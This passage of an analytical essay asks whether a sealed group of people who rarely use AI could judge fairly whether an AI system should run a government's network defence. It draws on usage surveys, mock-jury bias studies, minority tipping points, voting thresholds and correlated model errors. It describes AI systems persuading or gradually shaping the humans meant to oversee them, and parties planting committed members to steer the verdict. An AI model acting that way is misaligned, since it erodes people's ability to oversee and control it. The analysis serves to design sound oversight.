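
Someone who has never used an AI system has no archive to read. Organisers who recruited only such people could skip most of the work of compiling exposure histories, and might also keep out most persuaded and shaped members. But people who don't use AI also differ from other people in age, income and opinions.

### Who does not use AI

About half of American adults say they never use a chatbot, according to a February 2026 survey of 5,119 people reported in Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026). Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) shows that two thirds of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had not used generative AI in the three months before a 2025 survey. The income figures in the table come from the full report on the American survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues,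 2026).

| Group | Do not use AI |
|---|---|
| **United States, all adults** | 51% |
| Aged 18–29 | 34% |
| Aged 65 and over | 77% |
| Lower income | about 59% |
| Upper income | about 34% |
| **EU, aged 16–74** | 67% |
| Aged 16–24 | 36% |
| Aged 65–74 | 93% |
| High level of education | 51% |
| Little or no formal education | 78% |

A group drawn by lot from American non-users would therefore be older than the adult population as a whole. If about 47 per cent of adults are 50 or over, the survey's figures imply that about 62 per cent of non-users are in that age group, which would be about 7 members in a group of 12.

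Differences between countries are larger still. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 70.1 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. Cambodia had the lowest share in late 2025, at 5.1 per cent, according to Bug's *Globalno usvajanje AI 16,3% u 2025. godini, veći jaz sjevera i juga*, a Croatian summary of Microsoft's earlier figures.

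These estimates probably make non-use look more common than it is. Microsoft puts American use at 31.3 per cent, far below the 49 per cent in the February survey, even though Microsoft leaves out people over 64, who use AI least. It counts only people who used AI during the quarter. Its data come mainly from Windows computers and Microsoft products and only partly cover Apple devices, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) adds that the measure leaves out AI features built into other software and uses regional averages for some countries because they have too little data of their own.

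### Never used, stopped using and refusing to use

None of these surveys separates people who have never used AI from people who tried it and stopped. Someone who gave up chatbots last year could truthfully tell the American interviewers that they don't use them, and the European survey covered only a three-month period.

The difference matters because some effects of a conversation with an AI, such as a change in belief in a conspiracy theory, can last for months. But someone who has stopped using AI may still have an archive of past conversations that the organisers can read.

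The surveys have more data on refusal. Among American non-users, 54 per cent gave worry about their personal data as a major reason for not using chatbots, and 45 per cent said they don't trust them to be accurate. Forty per cent of non-users, or about a fifth of all adults, said they were "not at all likely" to start within a year. Some of them may just be uninterested, since lack of interest was the most common major reason, at 60 per cent.

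Other people use AI but deliberately limit how much. In a survey of 2,055 British adults, reported in صدى البلد's *رغم محاولات تقليل استخدامه.. تجنب الذكاء الاصطناعي أصبح شبه مستحيل*, 42 per cent said they do this. They would count as users in most statistics, though some may have had less contact with AI than someone who used it heavily for a year and then quit.

Still others would use AI if they could. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가*, argues that surveys mix people who reject AI with people who have been left behind. He cites a South Korean survey of 50,750 people in which 55.5 per cent did not use generative AI. The survey included children as young as three, so the figure for adults alone may be different. About a quarter of the non-users aged 60 or over said they didn't know how to use it. Such people have no objection to AI, and a relative could teach them to use it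 in an afternoon.

### How fast the pool is shrinking

For each year since 2023, the appendix to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives the share of Americans who have used ChatGPT. The table shows the share who have not.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 82% | 67% | 79% | 87% | 96% |
| 2024 | 77% | 57% | 73% | 83% | 94% |
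| 2025 | 66% | 42% | 59% | 75% | 90% |
| 2026 | 56% | 39% | 45% | 63% | 81% |

The researchers changed the question in 2026, so the latest drop is less certain than the earlier ones. If the figures are roughly right, the share of adults who don't use chatbots has fallen by about ten percentage points a year since 2024. The 2026 survey also suggests a similar pace for the coming year. About 21 per cent of non-users, or nearly 11 per cent of all adults, said they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. If they all did and nobody stopped, non-users would fall from 51 to about 40 per cent of adults by early 2027.

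The decline may slow before the share of non-users reaches zero. Among under-30s it was only 3 points in the last year. In Gallup's surveys of Generation Z, quoted in *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* (yegg, 2026), the share who never use AI fell only from 21 to 19 per cent between 2025 and 2026, while the share who are angry about it rose from 22 to 31 per cent. So a core of young people may continue to avoid AI, perhaps increasingly out of hostility to it.

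The steepest recent fall was among people aged 30 to 49, from 59 to 45 per cent. The organisers might look in this age group for people who have work experience and could serve for many years.

Elsewhere, the pool of people who have used AI little is larger and shrinking more slowly. In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age population used AI, one percentage point more than in the first quarter, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). In the Global South, the figure was 16.2 per cent.

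People can also leave the pool without deciding to use AI. Erhardt Graeff, a professor of social and computer science at Olin College of Engineering, expects "pockets of refusal" but thinks opting out will be unrealistic for most people, because companies are building AI into email, word processors and workplace software. He wrote this in *Epistemic Vigilance*, a collection of expert opinions from the Imagining the Digital Future Center.

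### The argument for choosing them

The case for choosing people from a low-exposure population has four premises.

1. AI has had little influence on people who have used it little.
2. People on whom AI has had little influence judge independently.
3. Organisers can identify people who have used AI little.
4. Enough of these people can do the group's work.

The first premise is the strongest of the four, but it is only partly true. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60 per cent of American adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, while 49 per cent use chatbots. Even if every chatbot user reads the summaries, 11 per cent of adults read them without using a chatbot. That is more than a fifth of the adults who don't use chatbots, and the true share is probably higher, since some chatbot users surely skip the summaries.

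Reading AI text can persuade people too. In the largest persuasion experiments, a 200-word message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model. An AI-written leaflet on network defence could therefore have much of the effect on a non-user that a chatbot would have. Colleagues can also pass on an AI's argument, and they will probably present it as their own.

A person who has never used an AI assistant can't have absorbed its opinions while writing with it, learned to trust it on small matters, or become attached to it. Most of what might shape a member over years comes from direct use, so choosing members who have used AI little protects better against this gradual shaping than against persuasion.

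### What non-users think about AI

The second premise has more serious problems. The group's question will most likely be about whether to trust AI, and many non-users have already answered a version of that question. At the survey's rates, five or six in a group of 12 non-users would cite distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason for avoiding them. Members' reasons for avoiding chatbots would hardly matter if the question were about farm subsidies.

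That distrust may be well founded, but choosing non-users selects for it whatever its source, and the members may all lean the same way. If such a group rejects an AI system, outsiders will reasonably wonder whether it would have rejected any AI system.

People who have barely heard of chatbots are less likely to have made up their minds about AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that 13 per cent of American adults, and 30 per cent of those aged 65 or over, had heard nothing about chatbots. Among the much smaller number who had heard nothing about AI in general, half were unsure how it would affect society, compared with 8 per cent of people who had heard a lot. That group had only 127 people, so the figure of half could be off by about 10 points, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

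Someone without a view on AI can still be influenced by others. A trade union, a church, a television channel or a rival government can reach a person who has never used a chatbot, and any of them may have a stake in the outcome. An AI company can reach the same person through ordinary advertising. Avoiding AI systems protects people only from influence through those systems, and organisers who treat it as general independence would overlook the other sources.

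### Finding non-users who can do the job

Anyone can claim not to have used AI, but the claim is hard to prove because a person who has never had an account and a person who is hiding one would both provide no account records. Once people know that non-use improves their chances of being selected, anyone who wants a place in the group has a reason to claim it.

The invented pool of 1,000 candidates shows how this could backfire. Suppose half the candidates don't use AI. Of the 200 persuaded candidates, 170 are users and 30 are non-users who picked up an AI's argument from a colleague or an article. If the organisers draw all 12 members from the 500 non-users, they should expect

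12 × 30/500 = 0.72

persuaded members, instead of 2.4. The chance of drawing none at all rises from about 7 per cent to 47 per cent, a large improvement.

Suppose an interested party hears about the rule and makes sure that its 5 recruited candidates all pass as non-users. They are then 5 among 500 instead of 5 among 1,000, and the chance that at least one gets in rises from about 6 per cent to 11 per cent. Halving the pool roughly doubles the risk from anyone who can fake the qualification. The organisers might accept that trade-off, but they should keep the rule secret for as long as possible.

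The fourth premise fails first for technical questions. A group deciding on network defence needs someone who understands how attackers get into networks, how defenders notice them, and what it would take to switch an automated system off. These people tend to have the education and income that go with heavy AI use, and their employers may require them to use it. If 1 adult in 100 has worked in network security, and 1 in 10 of those never uses AI, the organisers would have to screen about 4,000 adults to find four suitable members. These figures are also invented, and the true share who never use AI may be lower than 1 in 10.

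The group can hear from outside experts and judge their testimony, as juries and citizens' assemblies do, so its members don't need to be experts themselves. Twelve intelligent people can learn a lot about networks in a month. But the specialists will probably use AI every day, and members who know little about the subject must take more of what they say on trust. Choosing non-users can therefore make the witnesses, rather than the members, the source of AI influence. Textbooks printed before late 2022 are free of chatbot influence, but they can't describe the AI system the group has to judge.

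For technical questions, it seems better to prefer people who have seldom discussed the group's subject with an AI, even if they have used one for other work. A strict rule against AI users would also exclude people who test AI systems for a living.

### Whether inexperience protects or exposes

AI might easily mislead a person who has never used it. The 2026 conspiracy experiments give this worry some support, since frequent users of AI changed their beliefs less than others did.

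But participants who trusted AI more also changed their beliefs more. Many non-users trust it very little, and their distrust might offset the risk from their inexperience. People who don't use AI because they aren't interested or don't know how would have less of that protection, so knowing that someone is a non-user isn't enough to predict whether they would be persuaded. The results also don't show that experience itself protects anyone, because people who are hard to persuade may also be more comfortable using AI often.

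Distrust of AI protects a person only if they know that an AI is involved. Someone who refuses to use AI and would never believe a chatbot may read an AI-written report without special suspicion if it carries a human name. A frequent AI user might recognise the style.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the most extreme non-users, because participants are willing to chat with a computer for payment. A retired engineer who has avoided chatbots for years, for example, would probably not sign up.

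Inexperience with AI is dangerous mainly between selection and sealing, when an interested party could arrange for an inexperienced member to have a first long conversation with a persuasive system. The organisers can shorten that period to a few days, or seal members as soon as they accept. After sealing, no AI can talk to the members, but inexperience would still matter if the briefing papers contained AI-written arguments, so at least one member should know what to look for.

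### Why there is no distant town

When a whole community has heard too much about a case, an American judge can change the venue, moving the trial to a place where people have heard less. Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of the energy company Enron, asked for this after thousands of people in Houston lost their jobs or savings when the company collapsed in December 2001. The judge refused. A Houston jury convicted Skilling on 19 counts in 2006, and he argued on appeal that he could not have received a fair trial there.

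In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. The majority found it hard to believe that the Houston area, with more than 4.5 million people eligible for jury service, lacked 12 impartial ones. The news coverage was hostile, but it contained no confession or similar evidence that jurors could hardly forget. More than four years had passed between Enron's collapse and the trial. The jury had also acquitted Skilling of nine charges, which suggested that its members had not simply come to punish him.

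The Court contrasted the case with *Rideau v. Louisiana* (1963), in which it had overturned a conviction without asking what individual jurors believed. Local television had repeatedly shown the suspect confessing to a sheriff, in a parish of only about 150,000 people.

Part of this reasoning helps the organisers, because a large candidate pool will contain people with little exposure even when average exposure is high. Organisers need only 12 members, so they don't have to find a whole town without exposure. But the majority also relied on the trial judge's questioning of the jurors, which the three dissenting justices thought too superficial. Even thorough questioning would do little to identify bias that candidates can't recognise in themselves.

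The rest of the reasoning in Skilling's case works against the organisers. Coverage of Enron faded over the years, but AI use is growing, so waiting four years would leave them with a more exposed pool. Enron's collapse was also a local disaster. People in Denver had not lost their pensions in it and read different newspapers, whereas chatbot users in Denver and Houston talk to the same models.

AI use varies from place to place. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* gives figures for individual states and counties. The organisers could recruit in a county where few people use AI, but its residents would still see AI summaries when they search the web. Those with relevant expertise might well be the county's heaviest AI users.

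Recruiting abroad creates new difficulties. Microsoft attributes low use in the Global South to poor access to electricity, the internet and digital skills, and reports that only about 66 per cent of people there have internet access and 48 per cent have basic digital skills. People in the places least exposed to AI therefore often have the least experience of computer networks. A government is also unlikely to let foreign citizens judge the defence of its networks, though an international group might recruit from these places for a question about AI in general.

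### Setting aside a reserve early

The organisers might do better to recruit early than to recruit from remote places. They could choose a reserve of candidates now, while about half of American adults don't use chatbots, and ask them to avoid AI in case a group needs them later. They would record each person's opinions at the start as a baseline. Human teachers could also train the reserve in network security, which would strengthen the weakest of the four premises.

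Members of the reserve would harm their careers by using so little AI. Employers seeking particular AI skills advertise 62 per cent higher pay on average, according to a PwC analysis of more than a billion job advertisements, which Lee cites. Learning AI may raise a person's pay by less than that, because firms that want these skills may pay more anyway. £31,000 a year is therefore a high estimate of what a person earning £50,000 would give up.

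Suppose the organisers want 40 people still available after ten years, so that they can choose 12, and that a tenth of the reserve drops out every year. They would have to start with

40 / 0.9^10 ≈ 115 people

Adding up the number of people who remain in each of the ten years gives about 750 years of service, which would cost £23 million in compensation at £31,000 a year. A government could afford that, but it is less clear that it could find 115 capable people willing to do it. A network engineer who stays off AI for ten years may no longer be employable as one, and her knowledge of current systems would go out of date.

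Someone who has lived for years on payments for avoiding AI has a personal stake in the belief that AI can't be trusted, because the reserve has no purpose otherwise. The organisers could reduce this stake by guaranteeing the money whatever the group concludes, but a person who has given up promotions to avoid AI may still want the sacrifice to have been worthwhile. Those who volunteer for a decade without AI are also likely to be people who already refused to use it.

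A standing reserve also gives interested parties time to recruit its members. Montes's handlers approached her before she joined the agency they wanted to infiltrate, and the people on a list of 115 future judges would be worth a similar effort. To reduce this risk, the organisers could keep the list secret, choose far more people than they expect to need, and draw the 12 by lot only on the day of sealing.

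A milder promise would require candidates to give up much less. Members of the reserve could use AI for accounts, translation or computer code, but would agree not to discuss security, government or AI policy with it, and to keep their full archives for inspection. They would still pick up some habits from the systems they use, and the organisers would have to trust them to notice when a conversation strays into a forbidden subject. But an engineer could make this promise and keep her job, so the reserve might include people with relevant expertise.

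## How a few contaminated members affect the group

Even in a carefully chosen reserve, some people will break their promise, and an AI system may have persuaded others before they made it. The organisers should therefore expect a few contaminated members, and need to know how much harm those members could do.

### How many are likely to get in

If 5 of the 1,000 candidates in the invented pool have been recruited, the organisers have about a 6 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them, or 1.4 per cent after the sensitive lie detector test. Even without the test, the chance of drawing two or more is only about 1 in 800.

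Persuaded members, drawn from 200 candidates, will usually arrive in twos and threes. If *K* of the *N* candidates are persuaded, the chance that exactly *k* of the 12 members are persuaded is

C(*K*, *k*) × C(*N* − *K*, 12 − *k*) / C(*N*, 12)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. The top line counts the possible groups with exactly *k* persuaded members, and the bottom line counts all possible groups. Adding the results for *k* = 3 up to 12 gives the chance of three or more.

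| Persuaded members in the group | 200 of 1,000 candidates persuaded | 400 of 1,000 candidates persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 93% | 99.8% |
| At least three | 44% | 92% |
| At least seven (a majority) | 0.4% | 16% |

When the share of persuaded candidates doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, the chance of a persuaded majority rises about fortyfold, to about one in six. An organiser who guesses 20 per cent when the true share is 40 will therefore think a persuaded majority almost impossible. The table's figures are also based on a random draw. Organisers who instead pick the candidates who know most about AI may pick persuaded ones more often than chance would.

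### Biased members on mock juries

Nobody has studied persuaded members in a sealed group, but psychologists have given mock jurors slanted news and then watched them deliberate. Ruva and Guenther (2017), in *Keep your Bias to Yourself*, put 648 students on 126 juries. About a week before watching the trial of a woman accused of murdering her husband, some students read news that made her look bad, some read news that made her husband look bad, and the rest read something irrelevant. On some juries everyone had read the same kind of news, and on the others about half had read one kind and half another.

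The bias spread to students who had read irrelevant news. They gave higher guilt ratings if they deliberated with students who had read news against the defendant. These mixed juries leaned towards guilt about as much as juries on which everyone had read that news, so the unexposed half had not moderated the others.

Deliberating with people who had not read the same news sometimes reduced its influence. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Keep Your Bias to Yourself*, a summary of the experiment, reports that 74 per cent of the students who had read news against the husband would have acquitted before deliberating. After deliberation, the figure was 84 per cent among those who had deliberated only with each other and 64 per cent among those on mixed juries. But mixing the jury had no significant effect on how students interpreted the evidence or on their memory errors. A persuaded member might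 therefore go along with the group on one question and still bring the same bias to the next.

In a follow-up, *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me* (Ruva and Coy, 2020), 495 students on 96 juries watched footage from the real trial of a babysitter accused of killing an infant. Some had read articles against the babysitter, while others had read articles against the infant's parents, which weakened the prosecution's case. According to the University of South Florida's *Pretrial Publicity Hinders Prosecutors’ Ability to Prove Guilt*, juries in which everyone had read about the parents always acquitted, and juries that mixed these students with unexposed ones still acquitted 81 per cent of the time. With about 16 juries of each kind, though, one verdict changes the percentage by about 6 points.

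The articles against the babysitter had no such lasting effect. After deliberation, the students who had read them were no more likely to convict than unexposed students. Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* gives Ruva and Coy's explanation that discussion reminds jurors to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. An AI-free group might have a similar default if the organisers tell members to keep people in control of the networks unless the case for AI is clear. Discussion might then weaken a bias towards the AI system and strengthen a bias against it.

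*What Drives a Jury's Deliberation?* (Ruva, Diaz Ortega and O'Grady, 2022) examined 63 deliberations by 333 jurors to find out how the bias spreads. Jurors who had read slanted news discussed the trial evidence in a slanted way, and this explained how the bias against the defendant reached the unexposed jurors. A member persuaded by an AI system could likewise influence the others without mentioning the system, just by explaining what a briefing paper seems to show.

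Jurors also brought up facts they had read in the news. *From the Shadows into the Light* (Ruva and Guenther, 2015) describes an earlier experiment in which every jury that had read hostile news mentioned it despite being told not to, and members rarely corrected each other. In the 2022 analysis, jurors corrected each other somewhat more often, but still less than half the time, according to a brief that Bakhshay, Daftary Kapur and colleagues (2021), including Ruva, submitted to the US Supreme Court.

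### False facts from other members

An uncorrected mistake can end up in other people's memories. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (Cullen, Dilevski and colleagues, 2024), 275 people read a trial transcript and then discussed it in an online chatroom with what they thought were two other jurors, both scripted by the researchers. The scripted jurors gave wrong answers to four of the eight questions, and participants misremembered some kinds of wrong answer as trial evidence more often than others. Whether the wrong answers favoured the prosecution or the defence made no difference to participants' judgements of the case.

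In a second study, 339 people read a deliberation instead of taking part in one. Wrong details that favoured the defence moved their judgements towards the defence, and a judge's instruction about misinformation did not help.

Suppose a persuaded member repeats an AI assistant's claim that automated systems stop 95 per cent of attacks. Two weeks later, several others may remember reading that figure in the briefing papers. Members of an AI-free group can protect themselves better than these participants could, by keeping the papers on the table and asking each other to point to the page. That would catch invented figures, but not a member who quotes only the pages that support his view.

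### Doubts about the jury experiments

Jon Bruschke, a communication researcher at California State University, Fullerton, thinks psychologists exaggerate the effect of pretrial publicity. In 2016, he and his colleagues ran an experiment with trial materials that Ruva had supplied. News favourable to the defendant affected conviction rates, but hostile news did not, and they concluded that they had not replicated a robust publicity effect. The difference seemed to depend on whether everyone on a jury had read the same news and, to some extent, on whether jurors were asked for their opinions before they deliberated.

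Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity* sets out Bruschke's wider case. Experiments usually leave only weeks between the news and the trial, while real defendants often wait six months to two years, which gives jurors more time to forget. When Bruschke studied every federal murder trial over three years, he found the same conviction rate in heavily publicised cases as in cases with no publicity. But he also suggests that publicity may bring defendants more resources, and a better defence could hide a real bias among jurors.

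Other experiments suggest that deliberation can correct bias. Curley and colleagues describe a mock murder trial in which news hostile to the defendant led more individual jurors to vote guilty. After deliberation, guilty verdicts were about as common among these jurors as among those who had read favourable, neutral or no news.

Bruschke's point about delay applies more to a candidate who had one conversation with a chatbot last year than to someone who uses an AI system every day until the group is sealed. The length of the deliberation could matter too. Ruva and Coy's juries watched a 21-minute video and had 25 minutes to deliberate. A sealed group might have months, which would give it more time both to find a mistake and to adopt one.

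On Ruva's mixed juries, about half the members had read each kind of news. A group of 12 from the invented pool would more often have two or three persuaded members, and the experiments give no reliable estimate of how much so few could sway the others. The participants in the experiments also had sincere biases, and none had promised anyone a verdict.

### How small a committed minority can be

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) varied the size of a dissenting minority. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. The pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

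When confederates made up less than 25 per cent of a group, only about 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name by the end. When they made up 25 to 31 per cent, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

With the invented pool, a group of 12 has a 44 per cent chance of including at least three persuaded members, a quarter of the group. This does not mean that they would control 44 per cent of groups. The players had no reason to prefer one name except that other people used it, and they could not argue about which was better. A member deciding whether a government could take back control of its networks can ask the three persuaded members for their evidence and reject it. The three may also change their minds, which the confederates never did. Recruited members would behave more like confederates,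 but a group would be extremely unlikely to include three of them unless an interested party had planted many in the pool.

The naming game applies better to matters where a group mainly needs to agree, such as its vocabulary or the order in which it discusses questions. If three members always call the plan "an upgrade", the others may adopt the word for convenience, even though it makes handing over control sound routine.

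Even for conventions, there is no fixed threshold. Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25 per cent threshold to be universal. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives estimates from 3.5 to 40 per cent. In the mathematical model in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021), a very small minority can be enough if people have only a limited tendency to change their views.

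How easily a minority can sway a group also depends on what the majority already favours, at least among AI models. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), it took a larger minority to overturn a convention that the models already favoured than one they didn't. In one set of groups, the models dropped the less favoured convention without any minority pushing them. If people behave similarly, three persuaded members would sway the other nine more easily when years of AI use have already shaped those nine in the same direction.

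*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people and AI agents described an abstract shape to each other over 40 rounds. When agents made up a third of the group, instructing them to stick more firmly to their own descriptions reduced agreement by 9.6 per cent. But it more than doubled their influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, relative to their influence on the wording. The comparison with a sealed group is loose, because a sealed group contains no AI agents. Still, members persuaded by an AI beforehand could have the two advantages the paper identifies in the agents, which are that they start close together and change little. People also resisted copying a partner they took to be an AI, but they would have no such warning when a human colleague repeated an AI's argument.

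### Who can block and who can steer

If a group must be unanimous, one recruited member can prevent it from reaching any conclusion, which is enough for an interested party that wants delay. A deadlock would not expose the recruited member, because honest groups also deadlock. In the 2017 experiment, 29 per cent of the juries whose members had all read news against the defendant failed to reach a verdict.

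*Greater Knowledge Enhances Complainant Credibility and Increases Jury Convictions* describes six Australian jurisdictions where jurors trying some offences must first aim for a unanimous verdict. If they can't agree within a set time, the court accepts a vote of 11–1 or 10–2, depending on the jurisdiction.

A lower voting threshold makes it harder for contaminated members to block a plan but easier for them to steer the group towards one. Suppose three members will vote for AI network defence whatever they hear, and each of the other nine is equally likely to vote either way. Under simple majority rule, the plan needs seven votes, so only four of the nine have to support it. The chance that at least four do is 382/512, or about 75 per cent. With 12 undecided members and no committed ones, the plan's chance of passing would be about 39 per cent.

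| Votes needed to approve the plan | Members needed to block it | Chance of approval, no committed members | Chance of approval, three committed members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 6 | 39% | 75% |
| 10 of 12 | 3 | 2% | 9% |
| 11 of 12 | 2 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 12 of 12 | 1 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

These figures treat the nine votes as independent, which they would not be after weeks of discussion. They also assume that the question is evenly balanced. If the evidence against the plan is so strong that each of the nine has only a 10 per cent chance of supporting it, three committed members would secure a simple majority for it less than 1 per cent of the time. A minority has most power when the evidence is balanced, and organisers would probably reserve their group for questions like that.

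The right voting rule depends on which mistake would be worse. If the government can't easily reverse a handover, the organisers might require ten votes to approve it and accept that three members could stop it. A party that profits from the present system would then need only three members, while the AI system's maker would need ten, or enough persuasive members to win over the rest.

The organisers could also publish the vote count instead of a single verdict. If a recruited member votes against the other 11, the government still learns a good deal from the 11–1 result. A secret vote before discussion would also show how opinions changed. If support rises from four votes to ten, outsiders can ask which arguments changed six minds and check them. However, Bruschke's results suggest that asking people for their opinions at the start may affect how they deliberate.

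### When all the members share an error

Voting rules can limit the influence of a few members who each make a different mistake, but they don't help when most members have learned the same one. If all 12 members of a group have picked up the same faulty argument from AI systems, they may vote 12–0, and outsiders would read that as the strongest possible result.

Choosing people who used different AI systems may not prevent this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but accurate models tended to share mistakes even when they came from different companies.

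*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors defeat voting. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent.

People don't simply repeat what a model tells them, so the members' errors should be less alike than the models'. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro also compared human forecasts on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT's launch, and found no clear sign that the models had influenced them. But the test had only about a 23 per cent chance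 of detecting an influence of the estimated size, and the forecasters were unusually skilled.

Spiro also found that people's errors before ChatGPT varied across subjects in much the same way as the models' errors do now. He suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The comparison covers only five subjects, so it is weak evidence. If he is right, though, a group that has never used AI might make some of the same mistakes as an AI system, so its agreement with the system would be weaker evidence that the system is right.

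The organisers might set up two sealed groups and see whether they agree. This is a good defence against recruited members, since the chance that both groups contain one is only about 0.3 per cent in the unscreened pool. It is a poor defence against shared errors. Suppose every member scores the plan from −10 to 10, and the errors of any two members, in the same group or different ones, have a correlation of ρ. The correlation between the errors in the two groups' average scores is then

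12ρ / (1 + 11ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, within Spiro's range for human forecasters, the correlation between the two groups' errors is 0.75. It is much higher than the correlation between two individuals' errors because averaging cancels many of the members' individual errors but leaves the one they share. If members' errors were as closely correlated as the models' are, at 0.77, the correlation between the groups would be 0.98, and the second group would add almost nothing.

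### Mixing exposures or minimising them

A second group is more useful if its members' history of AI use differs from the first group's. The organisers could choose people who have used AI as little as possible, or people whose AI use has biased them in opposite directions. Suppose users of one AI system lean towards the plan by 2 points and users of another lean against it by 2. A group with six of each would have an average lean of zero. A group of twelve light users who each lean towards the plan by half a point would be slightly more biased on average.

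That only works if the leanings are opposite. If users of the second system also lean towards the plan, by 1 point, the mixed group's average lean is 1.5 points, three times that of the light users. Models from different companies often share errors, so organisers shouldn't assume that two models have different biases without first querying them or comparing their users' opinions.

The jury experiments give some reason to worry about mixing heavy AI users with people who have never used AI. In the 2017 experiment, unexposed jurors took on the bias of exposed jurors instead of correcting it. If the organisers want to know what people without AI influence think, they should ask those people before they deliberate with anyone else, or put them in a separate group.

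Organisers can also try to reduce a member's bias by presenting both sides. In *Exposure to Both Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, Ruva, Dickman and Mayes gave mock jurors eight news stories over 10 to 12 days. Some jurors read only stories hostile to the defendant or only favourable ones, while others read both kinds, which reduced or eliminated the bias. The sealed group's briefing could do the same by having human experts argue each side. This would help most with a persuaded member who had heard only one side, and less with one who had heard both from an AI assistant that chose weak arguments for one side.

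Minimising exposure can protect against a bias that all the models share and nobody has noticed, because the organisers don't need to know which way each model leans. But people who have used AI little are becoming scarcer, and many of them already distrust it. A low-exposure group and a mixed group, sealed separately, would at least have different weaknesses. If they disagreed, the organisers would have to compare the groups' reasons and check the evidence behind them, because the votes wouldn't show whether AI had misled the mixed group or distrust of AI had misled the low-exposure group.
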